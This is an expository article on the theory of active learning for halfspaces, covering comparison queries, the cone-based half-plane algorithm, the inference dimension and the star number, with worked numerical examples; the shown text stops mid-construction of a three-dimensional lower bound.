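# Comparison queries, enriched queries and the inference dimension in active learning

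## What does a learner save by choosing its questions?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples that an expert will label. It suits problems where raw data are plentiful but expert labels are hard to get. For example, a sequencing project produces huge numbers of peptide sequences, but determining the structure of even one takes careful work by a specialist. The learner usually starts with a pool of unlabelled points and tries to ask as few questions about them as possible. Researchers in active learning study how many fewer labels this learner needs than a passive learner, which has no say in which labelled examples it gets.

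Much of this theory concerns halfspaces. Each point is a list x of d numbers. A halfspace computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is an offset, and labels the point positive if the score is at least 0 and negative otherwise. The points with score 0 form the boundary, which is a single point when d = 1, a line when d = 2 and a hyperplane in general. The expert's answers follow a hidden scoring function f of this form, and in a label query the learner asks whether f(x) is at least 0 for one point x. For now the data are realizable, meaning that some halfspace gets every label right, and the expert never errs.

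### The passive baseline

The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives points drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a classifier that mislabels a new point from the same distribution with probability at most ε. The δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

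How many labelled examples this takes depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. Flexibility is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of the three corners of a triangle, but they cannot produce every labelling of any four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. So the VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is 3, and in d dimensions it is d + 1. Papers often write d for both the dimension of the space and the VC dimension, which does little harm here because the two differ by one.

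Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled the passive sample size. Up to a constant factor, a learner needs, and can manage with,

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension. The classical upper bound had an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. According to the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Hanneke removed it for improper learners, which may output a classifier from outside the class. For a halfspace in the plane with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 600 labels before the constant. Halving the permitted error doubles the bill, and it is this 1/ε that active learning tries to beat.

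Throughout, *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) reduces the statistical problem to a finite one. The learner draws n unlabelled points, where n is the number of labelled points a passive learner would need. It works out all n labels while asking about only a few of the points, then runs any passive learner on the labelled pool. The passive guarantee carries over because the labels are exactly those the expert would have given. The remaining problem is to count the questions needed to label n points.

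### A line, and then a circle

A learner that chooses its questions saves many labels when the points lie on a line. Let the pool be n points in increasing order and let the classifier be a threshold, positive on one side of some cut and negative on the other. The learner first asks for the labels of the two end points. If they agree, every point between them has the same label and the learner can stop. If they differ, the learner asks about the middle point, keeps the half whose end points have different labels, and repeats. This takes at most about log n + 2 labels (with logarithms to base 2), so a pool of a million points needs about 22. To reach error ε, the learner needs a pool that grows like 1/ε, but the number of labels grows like log(1/ε). Halving the error therefore requires twice the pool and one more label.

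Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, showed that binary search does not generalize to higher dimensions, even to d = 2. Suppose n distinct points lie on a circle. Because a circle curves everywhere, a line can separate any one of them from the other n − 1. If the expert answers "positive" each time, then after n − 1 answers either all n points are positive or the one the learner skipped is negative. Some line produces each of these labelings, so the learner must ask about every point, whatever order it chooses. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* that this holds for any n distinct points on the circle, so the learner must still ask about all n even when it knows the direction of the boundary to within an arbitrarily narrow cone.

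A learner that may get k of the n labels wrong still needs a number of queries proportional to n/k. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, gives the corresponding argument for a continuous distribution on the circle. He divides the circle into about 1/ε arcs, each with probability ε. One candidate classifier labels everything positive, and each of the others makes a single arc negative. A positive answer rules out only the classifier whose negative arc contains the queried point. If the negative arc is chosen at random, the learner has to query about half the arcs to have an even chance of finding it. It therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels, the same as for passive learning, and a bigger pool makes no difference for these targets. At an error of 0.1%, it needs roughly a thousand labels, whereas a threshold on a line would need about ten.

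### How special is the bad case?

The circle bound applies to the worst target, and most targets on the circle need far fewer labels. Once the learner has found one positive and one negative point, it can use binary search to locate the two places where the boundary crosses the circle. If the rarer class has share p, finding its first point by random queries takes about 1/p labels, and the searches add about log(1/ε). A lopsided split therefore takes more labels than an even one. Dasgupta's 2004 paper shows that the expected number of labels is O(log n) when averaged over all the labelings that a line can give to n points on the circle.

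That might suggest that only rare classes cause trouble, or only data on a circle. Neither is quite right. Dasgupta notes that an extra dimension and one extra point turn the same example into one with balanced classes. And Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, prove a lower bound for Gaussian data, about as benign a distribution as theorists use. With m points in the pool, a learner that has only label queries needs roughly d/(ε log m) of them, against roughly d/ε for passive learning. To do substantially better it needs a pool exponentially large in some power of the dimension. Their intuition again starts from the rare class. The first rare point costs about 1/p labels, and in high dimension it gives little help in finding the second, because random Gaussian points are nearly perpendicular to one another. The learner keeps paying about 1/p until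 it has found around d of them. (The bound concerns halfspaces with an arbitrary offset; when the boundary must pass through the origin, labels alone do well on such data.)

The size of the pool matters because a large enough pool may contain unusually informative points. Dasgupta's 2005 paper gives an example in three dimensions. The data lie on a circle at height 1, apart from a tiny share τ on a second circle at height 0, and every candidate boundary is a plane through the origin. A plane that cuts off only a sliver of the upper circle still cuts the lower one exactly in half. The learner can therefore use binary search on the lower circle to find out where on the upper circle to look for a positive and a negative point, and it needs about log(1/ε) labels in total. However, it must draw on the order of 1/τ unlabelled points to get any from the lower circle.

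Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, shows that if the distribution reaches every region of the space and puts no probability on any hyperplane, an unlimited pool reduces the number of labels needed to about d log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors in d and terms for the confidence. The learner in effect waits for a pool point close enough to the one it would like to ask about. But in three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, there is such a distribution on which the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels. I read this as replacing labels with unlabelled data, with no bound on the amount of unlabelled data that holds for all such distributions.

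For worst-case distributions, the star number of a class is an exact criterion for whether choosing questions saves labels. It is the largest s for which there are s points and one classifier in the class such that, for each point, some other classifier in the class disagrees with the first at that point and at none of the other s − 1. The star number is 2 for thresholds on a line. It is infinite for halfspaces in the plane, because a line can separate any one point on a circle from any number of others. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates a 2015 theorem of Hanneke and Yang: for an infinite class, label queries on a pool achieve a rate of log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and otherwise need at least on the order of 1/ε. Restricting the class can therefore restore the saving. If the boundary has one of D known directions,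 as Black and colleagues assume, then D + log n labels are enough for any n points, up to a constant. This is useful when the rule is a cutoff on a single feature, with one direction per feature, but not when the learner is trying to find the direction itself.

### The floor under every yes/no question

New kinds of yes/no question can't reduce the number of answers a learner needs below log N in the worst case, where N is the number of labelings of the pool that halfspaces can produce. Each question splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and in the worst case the true labeling is in the larger one, so each answer rules out at most half of them.

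For n points in general position in d dimensions (no three on a line in the plane, and so on), the exact count is

N = 2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of a. With d = 1 this is 2n. A million points then require at least 21 questions, so the binary search with its 22 is almost perfect. With d = 2 the formula gives n(n−1) + 2, which is also Dasgupta's count for the circle. For a million points that is about 10¹² labelings, or 40 questions, while label queries may need the full million.

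When d is fixed, the number of labelings N grows like n^d, so the lower bound is about d log n questions. For a million points in ten dimensions, d log n is 199, and the exact count of labelings gives 179. This bound applies to any questions with two possible answers. It does not cover a learner that may misclassify a fraction ε of the points, because that learner need not identify the labeling exactly. For that case, *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) cites a lower bound of about d log(1/ε) for arbitrary yes/no questions on log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussians.

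A learner with no restrictions on its questions could come close to this floor by repeatedly splitting the list of labelings in half and asking which half contains the true one, but no human expert could answer that. Membership queries are more restricted but still cause problems. They ask for the label of any point, including one the learner has made up, which may mean nothing to the person looking at it. Kane and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum as a warning that such queries can work badly in practice. So the extra questions have to be ones that people can answer about points in the pool.

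### Comparison queries

A natural candidate is the comparison query, in which the learner picks two points x and y from the pool and asks whether f(x) is at least f(y), in other words, which of the two is more positive. In an example from Kane and colleagues, the learner uses a label query to ask whether a person liked a film, and a comparison query to ask which of two films the person preferred. A comparison can distinguish points that have the same label. If f(x) = 10 and f(y) = 1000, both points are positive, but y is more so.

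For halfspaces, a comparison has a simple algebraic reading. Subtract one score from the other:

f(x) − f(y) = (w·x + b) − (w·y + b) = w·(x − y).

The offset b cancels, so the answer to the comparison is the label of the vector x − y under the halfspace with the same weights w and offset 0. A comparison is therefore a membership query about an artificial point that will rarely be in the pool. If x and y are films, their difference is not a film that anyone could say they liked, but people often say which of two films they preferred.

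Because of this cancellation, comparisons alone cannot locate the boundary, however many the learner asks. Adding a constant to f moves the boundary but leaves every comparison unchanged. In the example above, subtracting 500 from all scores makes x negative (−490) and leaves y positive (500), but y still has the higher score. A large enough positive or negative constant gives every point in the pool the same label. Comparisons also can't determine which of two points is nearer the boundary, because the nearer point has the lower score if both are positive and the higher score if both are negative. A learner with comparison queries therefore needs label queries as well, and its query complexity counts both.

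On the circle, a comparison supplies the information that labels lack. If the learner knew which of the n points had the lowest score, a positive label on that point would prove all the others positive. But finding the lowest by a plain knockout takes n − 1 comparisons, and sorting the whole pool takes about n log n, which is worse than asking for every label. To save questions, the learner has to compare only a few points and infer the rest from the geometry. Kane and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in the plane with an expected O(log n) questions, labels and comparisons combined.

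## How can comparisons reveal labels that nobody gave?

The half-plane algorithm of Kane and colleagues works in rounds. In each round the learner asks about 30 points and then works out the labels of many others from where they lie. It knows the coordinates of every point in the pool, so this second part costs no questions. A round has five steps:

1. Draw 30 points at random from those whose labels are still unknown.
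2. Ask for the label of each one.
3. Use comparisons to find q, the positive point with the lowest score, and v, the negative point with the highest score. These are the points of each kind nearest the boundary.
4. Draw the convex hull of the 30-point sample's positive points, the outline a rubber band would take around them. The point q is one of its corners. Call the corners on either side of it p and r. Do the same for the negative points around v.
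5. Extend the two hull edges at q indefinitely and label every pool point in the cone between them positive. Label every pool point in the corresponding cone at v negative.

The learner then sets aside all the points it has labelled and starts again on the rest. It stops when nothing remains.

### Why everything in the cone has the same label

Every point x in the cone at q has the form

x = q + α(p − q) + β(r − q), with α and β at least 0.

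In other words, one can reach x from q by going some distance in the direction of p and then some distance in the direction of r. As before, the offset b cancels in each difference, so

f(x) = f(q) + α[f(p) − f(q)] + β[f(r) − f(q)].

Neither bracket can be negative, because q has the lowest score of the three. So f(x) is at least f(q), which is at least 0 because q is positive. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that every point in the cone at v scores at most f(v), which is below 0. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so the expert never has to give a numerical score.

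For example, suppose the hidden function is f(x, y) = x + y − 1 and the learner has asked about q = (1, 1), p = (3, 0) and r = (0, 4). Their scores are 1, 2 and 3. The learner doesn't see these scores. It knows only that all three points are positive and that neither p nor r scores below q. The directions from q are p − q = (2, −1) and r − q = (−1, 3). Now take the pool point (3, 5), about which nobody has asked anything:

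(3, 5) = (1, 1) + 2(2, −1) + 2(−1, 3).

Here α = β = 2, so (3, 5) must be positive. Its actual score is 7, which matches 1 + 2·1 + 2·2.

The three labels alone would not determine the label of (3, 5). They determine the label of every point inside the triangle pqr, because a halfspace that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle. But α + β is at most 1 inside the triangle and is 4 at (3, 5), so (3, 5) lies outside it. The rule g(x, y) = 6 − x − y gives q, p and r the scores 4, 3 and 2, so it agrees with all three labels, yet it gives (3, 5) a score of −2. The comparisons rule g out, because g gives q the highest of the three scores.

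When the learner has both positive and negative labels, it can sometimes infer labels outside the triangle. For example, a negative label at (0, 0) would imply that (3, 5) is positive. The segment between those two points passes through the triangle, where every point is positive, and a segment with two negative ends can't contain a positive point.

### What the answers leave open

A point outside the cone may still be positive. The point (5, −2) has a true score of 2, higher than q's, but reaching it from q takes α = 9/5 and β = −2/5, and the negative β puts it outside the cone. The rule 4x + 6y − 9 gives q, p and r the scores 1, 3 and 15, which fits every answer so far, but it gives (5, −2) a score of −1. The learner can't yet prove the point's label, so it leaves the point for a later round. A learner that may leave points unlabeled but never labels one wrongly is called reliable.

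More comparisons can widen the cone. The algorithm searches only for the lowest-scoring positive point, so it may never compare r with p. That comparison would show that r scores at least as high as p, making r − p = (−3, 4) another direction in which the score cannot fall. Adding this vector to q gives (−2, 5), which lies outside the original cone but which the learner could now label positive.

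*Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) shows exactly which labels the learner can infer when all the sampled points have the same label. Suppose they are positive and the learner knows their full order. It can then label only the points in a single cone. The cone's tip is the lowest-scoring sampled point, and its sides follow the two most widely separated directions x − y for which f(x) is at least f(y). The learner cannot infer the label of a point outside the cone, because a boundary along one of the cone's sides fits all the answers and makes the point negative, while the same boundary moved far enough away also fits them and makes the point positive.

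The half-plane algorithm uses the narrower cone because it takes fewer comparisons to find. Sorting 30 points can take more than a hundred, whereas finding q and v takes at most 29.

### Four points with the same label

The cones are useful only if they contain many of the remaining points. They do, because among any four points in the plane with the same label, the label of at least one follows from the answers about the other three.

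Suppose the four points are positive and q has the lowest score. The other three then lie on the line through q parallel to the boundary, or on its higher-scoring side. The directions from q to these points are therefore within a half-turn of one another, so one direction is in the middle and is a nonnegative combination of the outer two. By the cone argument, the point in that direction is positive, and the learner needs no answer about it. In the example above, (3, 5) is the middle point, between p and r.

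The exception is when the outer two directions are exactly opposite, because then their combinations all lie on one line. In that case q lies on the segment between the two outer points, so their positive labels imply that q is positive too.

The four corners of a square lie on a circle, so if all four are positive, the learner can't infer any corner's label from the other three labels alone. Once comparisons reveal which corner scores lowest, the learner can infer that the opposite corner is positive, because its score is the sum of the other two corners' scores minus the lowest score. This reasoning depends on the plane, where directions within a half-turn have an order. In three dimensions they don't, and the reduction in queries can disappear.

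### The bill for a million points

Each round uses 30 label queries and at most 29 comparisons, which Kane and colleagues round up to 60 questions. The number of rounds depends on how many points fall inside the cones.

To estimate the fraction of the remaining points that a round labels, imagine that the learner draws 31 points, sets one aside at random, and runs the round on the other 30. If the point set aside is positive, the cone can miss it only if it is the lowest-scoring positive point of the 31 or one of the lowest-scoring point's two neighbours on the hull. Removing any other positive point leaves the cone unchanged, with the removed point inside. The same holds for negative points, so at most six of the 31 points can be missed. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 6/31, and a round labels at least 25/31 of the remaining points on average, or about 81%.

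The learner therefore has at least a 61% chance of labelling half or more of what remains. If it labelled less than half more than 39% of the time, the average share left over would be above 6/31. Kane and colleagues state the guarantee as at least a 50% chance, and prove a version of it for other classifiers too.

If each round has an even chance of halving the remaining points, each halving takes two rounds on average. Labeling a million points takes about 20 halvings, or about 40 rounds and 2,400 questions. With label queries alone, it could take as many as a million questions.

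The figure of 2,400 is a loose upper bound. If each round leaves at most 6/31 of the points on average, about ten rounds are enough, or roughly 600 questions. The looser bound doesn't help with pools of fewer than about 1,200 points, because it is larger than the pool itself and the learner could simply ask for every label.

These averages are over the learner's random draws and hold for any arrangement of the points and any boundary, so they also apply to the circle on which label queries fail. Suppose every point on the circle is positive except perhaps one, and all 30 sampled points are positive. Then q's neighbours on the hull, p and r, are the sampled points on either side of it around the circle. The cone at q contains the whole circle except the two arcs that join q to p and r, so any negative point must be on one of those arcs. When every point is positive, the arcs contain less than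 a tenth of the unsampled points on average.

Between rounds, the learner solves two linear equations for each remaining point to find α and β, then checks their signs. It could infer more from the same answers by testing whether any halfspace that fits them gives the point the other label. This test is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

### Forgetting most of the answers

The algorithm stores the whole pool of unlabelled points, which can take a lot of memory. Kane and colleagues remarked that half-planes should need only a few stored points, and Hopkins and colleagues work out how. Five points are enough to describe the widest cone for one label: its tip, and two pairs that give the directions of its sides.

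In this version, the points arrive one at a time. The learner ignores any point whose label its stored answers already determine. It collects the others until it has 30 with the same label, asks for all the labels and comparisons among these and the stored points of that label, and works out the new cone. It then keeps only the five points that describe the cone. Those five determine every label that the full set of answers would have determined.

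After on the order of log(1/(εδ)) questions, the learner has a classifier that never mislabels a point and, with probability at least 1 − δ, abstains on at most a fraction ε of new points. The memory it needs does not grow as ε shrinks, but the number of unlabelled points it must look at grows roughly like 1/ε.

### The cone without labels, and without comparisons

Half of the cone argument needs no labels. If q has the lowest score in a sample, every point in its cone scores at least as high as q, whatever the sign of f(q). A learner looking for the lowest-scoring point in the whole pool can therefore keep q, discard the rest of its cone and sample again. When the pool is large, this procedure takes far fewer comparisons than the n − 1 of a plain knockout tournament.

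Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) adapt this framework to optimization in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*. Given n items with hidden weights and a list of permitted sets of items, the learner must find the permitted set with the lowest total weight. It may ask only which of two permitted sets is lighter. There may be as many as 2^n permitted sets, but the number of comparisons needed grows only like n², up to logarithmic factors. The computing time may still be exponential.

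Comparisons can help even when nobody answers them. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that receives a stream of T points and must predict each label, or abstain, before seeing the true label. Most of the points are drawn at random, but an adversary can insert others. The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on a random point, but not for abstaining on a point the adversary inserted.

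For half-planes, the learner considers pairs of past points and tracks which outcomes of comparing them are still possible, given the labels of the other points. If one label for the new point would eliminate many of these outcomes, the learner predicts the other label. Otherwise it abstains. A wrong prediction therefore eliminates many outcomes, which can't happen often. The expected total of mistakes and charged abstentions grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the average per point tends to zero. Edelman and Goel contrast this with an earlier result, which showed that if a learner can't abstain, an attacker can prevent it from learning half-planes reliably by adding correctly labelled points.

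## What is the inference dimension, and why does it set the number of queries?

The half-plane algorithm needs few questions because any four points with the same label include one whose label follows from the answers about the other three. Its random samples and repeated halving would work for any classifier with a similar property, perhaps with a larger number in place of four. Kane and colleagues define this number for a general class of classifiers, call it the inference dimension, and show that it controls how many questions a learner needs.

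### When one point becomes redundant

The inference dimension depends on a set X of possible points, a class of scoring functions on X, and a list of permitted questions, for example all labels and comparisons. Answers to these questions determine a point's label if every function in the class that fits the answers gives the point that label. The inference dimension is the smallest whole number k such that, for every k points in X and every f in the class, the label of at least one of the points is determined by the answers to all permitted questions about the other k − 1. If no such k exists, the inference dimension is infinite.

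Which of the k points is redundant may depend on f, so the learner can't know beforehand which one to skip. A set of more than k points also contains a redundant point, because any k of its points include one and further answers never cancel an inference. The value of k depends on X as well as on the classifiers. Removing some points from X or allowing more kinds of question can lower it.

For thresholds on a line, k = 3 with label queries alone. Two points are too few because one point's label doesn't determine the other's. With three points, if all the labels agree, the middle one follows from the outer two. Otherwise, the middle point agrees with exactly one of its neighbours, say the left one. The label then changes between the middle and right points, and it can change only once along the line, so the left point's label follows from the other two.

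For half-planes, any seven points include four with the same label, so the four-point argument gives k ≤ 7. Kane and colleagues state in a footnote that the exact value is 5, and Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, use that figure too. A small example shows that k can't be 4. Let the hidden function be f(x, y) = x + y + 1, and take the corners of a triangle together with the point at its centre:

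| Function | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | Point whose label differs from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x + y + 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | – |
| 2x + 2y − 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −5 | (0, 0) |
| −2x + 4y + 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| 4x − 2y + 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| x + y + 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | (−1, −1) |

Each of the lower four functions gives one point a different label than f does, but matches f on the labels and the order of the scores at the other three points. So the learner can't infer the label of any one of these four points, however many questions it asks about the other three.

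### From redundant points to a shrinking pool

Suppose the learner can find the answers to all permitted questions about m points by asking q(m) of them. With labels and comparisons, q(m) is about m + m log m, because the learner can ask for every label and then sort the points by score, and the sorted order contains the answer to every comparison. Kane and colleagues prove that the learner can then label any pool of n points with an expected number of questions of at most

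2 · q(4k) · log n.

The proof first counts the points whose labels follow from the others. For a fixed hidden function f, any set of 4k + 1 points contains at least k points, so one of them has a label that follows from the rest. We set that point aside and repeat the step with the remaining points until only k − 1 are left, which removes 3k + 2 points. Each removed point's label followed from the points that remained at that step, so it also follows from all 4k other points in the original set. Kane and colleagues need only 3k + 1 such points. In the general form that Hopkins and colleagues give, at least n − k + 1 of any n points have labels that follow from the rest.

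The learner draws 4k random points from the pool and finds all the answers about them. As with the half-plane algorithm, this is equivalent to drawing 4k + 1 points and leaving one out at random. By the count above, at least 3k + 1 of those points have labels that follow from the answers about the others. The omitted point is therefore one of them with probability at least (3k + 1)/(4k + 1), which is slightly more than 3/4. So the answers about 4k points determine, on average, at least three quarters of the remaining labels.

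Because the learner labels an average of 3/4 of the remaining points in each round, it has at least an even chance of labelling half or more of them. As with half-planes, it needs two rounds per halving on average and about log n halvings, but each round now takes q(4k) questions. Once fewer than 4k points remain, the learner asks about all of them.

The learner doesn't need to know k to avoid mistakes. It labels a point only when the label follows from the answers, so samples that are too small slow it down but don't cause errors. If it labels few points in a round, it can double the sample size.

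The same count gives a guarantee for a passive learner, as Hopkins and colleagues point out in their paper on the power of comparisons. If the learner receives m random points with all their labels and comparisons, the chance that it can't infer the label of a new point is at most (k − 1)/(m + 1). About k/ε points are therefore enough for it to abstain on at most a fraction ε of new points, on average. For half-planes with ε = 1% and k = 5, that means 399 points. This bound holds for every distribution, but the number of points still grows like 1/ε because the learner can't choose which points it gets.

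### The price of sorting

For half-planes with k = 5, a round uses 20 points. The learner asks for 20 labels and makes about 86 comparisons to sort the points, so each round takes about 106 questions. A pool of a million points needs about 40 rounds, or about 4,200 questions. With the easier bound k = 7, it would need about 6,500 questions.

The half-plane algorithm had a bound of 2,400 for the same pool. It draws larger samples but looks only for the points nearest the boundary, which takes far fewer comparisons than sorting. For an arbitrary class, nobody knows in advance which comparisons will matter, so the general proof has the learner find them all. The difference is larger still for thresholds, where k = 3 and labels suffice. Then q(m) = m and the theorem's bound is 2 · 12 · log n questions, or about 480 for a million points, compared with 22 for binary search.

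*Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) lowers the general bound in two ways. In one, the learner draws 2k points at a time and can then infer at least half of the pool on average. The expected number of remaining points therefore at least halves in every round, so about log n rounds are enough. For half-planes, each round has 10 points and about 43 questions, and the total number of questions for a million points falls below 900.

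They also sort with fewer comparisons. Michael Fredman showed in 1976 that if only M orders of m items are possible, 2m + log M comparisons can always find the right one. If the list may be in any order, M is m! and this doesn't help. Here, however, the learner knows where the points lie, and linear scores can't put them in every order. As the direction of w turns through a full circle, two points in the plane swap places only when w is perpendicular to the line through them, which happens twice. Without ties, m points therefore have at most m(m − 1) possible orders. For 20 points that is 380, out of more than 10¹⁸ conceivable ones, and Fredman's bound gives about 49 comparisons instead of 86. In d dimensions, the number of orders is at most (2em²)^d, where e is about 2.718. The number of comparisons in a round then grows like k + d log k instead of k log k.

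All these totals are averages over the learner's random samples, so an unlucky learner may need more queries. Kane and colleagues remove the element of luck by proving that every sufficiently large pool contains a fixed set of points, of size proportional to k + d log k, whose answers determine at least an eighth of the pool whatever the hidden function is. One set can work for infinitely many functions because what a learner can infer from 2k points depends only on the pattern of answers about them, and halfspaces produce at most about k^(cd) patterns, for some constant c. The chance that a random set fails because of any one pattern falls exponentially with the size of the set. A set of the stated size therefore makes the total chance of failure less than 1, so some set works for every pattern. Using such a set in each round gives a bound of order (k + d log(dk)) · log n queries that holds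 in every case.

### What the inferences cost in computing time

For halfspaces in any dimension, the learner can test whether a label follows from its answers with the same kind of linear program as for half-planes. The unknowns are the d weights and the offset, and each answer is a linear inequality in them. A positive label on x means w·x + b ≥ 0, and a comparison that ranks x above y means w·(x − y) ≥ 0. The learner first finds one halfspace that satisfies all the inequalities. Then, for each remaining point, it solves a linear program that minimizes or maximizes that point's score subject to the same inequalities.

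These programs are small. After sorting 20 points in the plane, the learner has 20 labels and 19 comparisons between neighbours in the order, which give 39 inequalities in three unknowns. If each round labels three quarters of the remaining points on average and the learner keeps everything it infers, a pool of a million points takes about 1.3 million such tests. Kane and colleagues give a looser general bound on the number of tests, which grows like n log n for a pool of n points and is still polynomial.

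A learner that asks few questions can still need a lot of computation. If the pool consists of all 2^N corners of an N-dimensional cube, the number of questions grows only a little faster than N², but testing the corners one by one takes at least on the order of 2^N steps. Kane and colleagues left open whether a learner could avoid this. For classifiers whose scores are not linear in the unknown parameters, the test may not be a linear program, and the bound on questions then implies nothing about running time.

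### Why a large inference dimension forces many questions

The matching lower bound depends on how many points a single query can involve. Kane and colleagues call a query t-local if its answer depends on the scores of at most t points. Label queries are 1-local and comparison queries are 2-local.

If the inference dimension is greater than k, there are k points and a function f for which no point's label can be inferred from the answers about the other k − 1 points. This means that for each point z, another function in the class gives z the opposite label but agrees with f on every permitted question about the other points. The four lower rows of the table above show such functions.

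Suppose the expert answers according to f. If the learner has asked fewer than k/t questions, they have involved fewer than k points, so at least one point z has never come up. Both f and the rival for z fit every answer so far, but they disagree about z. The learner therefore needs at least k/t questions to be sure of all the labels, however it chooses them. For comparisons, t = 2, so it needs at least k/2. Asking for all k labels directly takes k questions, so comparisons can save at most half the questions on such a set.

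Dasgupta's circle is the case t = 1, where f labels every point positive and each rival labels a single point negative. The example fails when comparison queries are allowed, because most of the rivals order the other points differently than f does.

Allowing the learner some errors helps little. Suppose the distribution is uniform over the k points, and the expert answers according to the rival for a point z chosen at random. If the learner asks fewer than k/(2t) questions, they involve fewer than half the points, so they miss z with probability at least 1/2. The learner then has to guess which of the more than k/2 remaining points has the unexpected label, and it guesses correctly with probability at most 2/k. For k of at least 3, the learner therefore fails with probability at least 1/6, and when it fails it mislabels at least 1/k of the distribution. To achieve an error below ε = 1/k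 with confidence above 5/6, it needs at least 1/(2tε) questions.

The lower bound depends on the limit on t. Suppose at most one point in the pool is negative, and the expert can say whether a group of points contains a negative. The learner can find the exception in about log n questions by splitting the pool repeatedly. But the inference dimension is infinite, because when every point is positive, answers about the other points never reveal the label of the last one. A single question here can involve half the pool, so k/t is tiny and the lower bound is too weak to be useful.

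### With labels alone

When the learner can ask only for labels, the inference dimension is one more than the star number, which Hanneke and Yang introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014; journal version 2015). The star number s is the size of the largest set of points in which, for some classifier, any one label could change without the others changing. No label in such a set follows from the rest, so s + 1 is the first size at which some label must. For half-planes, both numbers are infinite with labels alone, but comparisons reduce the inference dimension to 5.

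Hanneke and Yang give an example in between. The points lie on the line from 0 to 1, and each classifier is positive on one interval of width at least w and negative elsewhere. If the points are slightly more than w/2 apart, an interval of width w centred on one of them reaches neither neighbour and makes only that point positive. A learner that receives only negative labels therefore has to check every point. About 2/w points fit on the line, and Hanneke and Yang show that the star number exceeds this by at most 2. With w = 0.01, the star number is between 200 and 202. If intervals can be arbitrarily short, the star number is infinite.

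For noiseless labels and an infinite class, Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of queries in the worst case is, up to constant factors, at least the largest of

min(s, 1/ε), d and log(1/ε),

where d is the VC dimension, and at most s · log(1/ε). The first of these terms shows when the saving begins. In the interval example, a learner that wants an error of 2% needs on the order of 50 labels, and at 1% it needs on the order of 100, so the number grows like 1/ε just as in passive learning. Only for errors well below 1/200 does the finite star number begin to help.

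Before this work, researchers had proposed several other measures of how hard a class is for active learning, including the disagreement coefficient and the splitting index. These measures depend on the distribution or the data, and different algorithms had led to different measures. Hanneke and Yang show that almost all of them equal the star number s in the worst case (for the splitting index, the reciprocal does). A large star number is therefore a property of the class itself, and switching to another algorithm that also relies on labels doesn't avoid the difficulty in the worst case.

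### Logarithmic, or no better than 1/ε

If each question involves a bounded number of points, the upper and lower bounds divide classes into two kinds. When k is finite, a learner can label a pool as large as a passive learner's sample with a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), for fixed d, k and δ. When k is infinite, there are bad sets of every size, so for every small ε some distribution requires on the order of 1/ε questions, which is at most a constant factor fewer than passive learning needs. No class has a worst-case rate in between, such as the square root of 1/ε.

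A finite k is useful only if it is small compared with 1/ε. Every subset of a bad set is also bad, so a class with inference dimension k has bad sets of every size up to k − 1. If k is 1,000, some distributions still require at least 1/(4ε) labels and comparisons for errors down to about 0.1%. The number of queries starts to grow logarithmically in 1/ε only at smaller errors.

There is also a gap between the lower and upper bounds. The learner may need k/2 questions because of a bad set, and it needs about d log n to distinguish the possible labelings of the pool. Together, these lower bounds grow like k + d log n, whereas the upper bound grows like k log k · log n, or (k + d log k) · log n with Fredman's sorting. For a million points in the plane, distinguishing the labelings alone requires 40 questions, and the best general upper bound above is close to 900.

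With labels only, the gap has the same form, with the sum of s and log(1/ε) in the lower bound and their product in the upper bound. Hanneke and Yang give examples of classes at both ends of the gap in most of the settings they study, so closing it would require another measure besides s and d. With comparisons, the method of Kane and colleagues takes on the order of d log d · log n queries in an important special case, where every coordinate of every point is −1, 0 or 1. They conjectured in 2017 that d log n would be enough.

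The dichotomy concerns the worst distribution, which may change with ε, so an infinite k doesn't show that comparisons fail on any particular data set. Halfspaces in three or more dimensions have infinite inference dimension when the points are unrestricted, but they can be learned with few queries under restrictions on the points or the margin. For random data, Hopkins and colleagues use an average-case version of the inference dimension, the probability that n random points include none whose label follows from the others.

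## When do comparisons stop helping, and what restores the saving?

Comparisons can stop helping once the points have three dimensions. The four-point argument for the plane requires one direction to lie between the others, but in three dimensions the directions can spread apart like the legs of a tripod, so that none does. Kane and colleagues use this to build sets of any size in which no point's label follows from the answers about the rest.

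### A bad set in three dimensions

The construction starts with functions on the whole numbers 1 to n, which stand in for the points. Fix M = 10 and, for i = 0, 1, …, n, let

g_i(j) = M^j (1 − 2(j − i)²).

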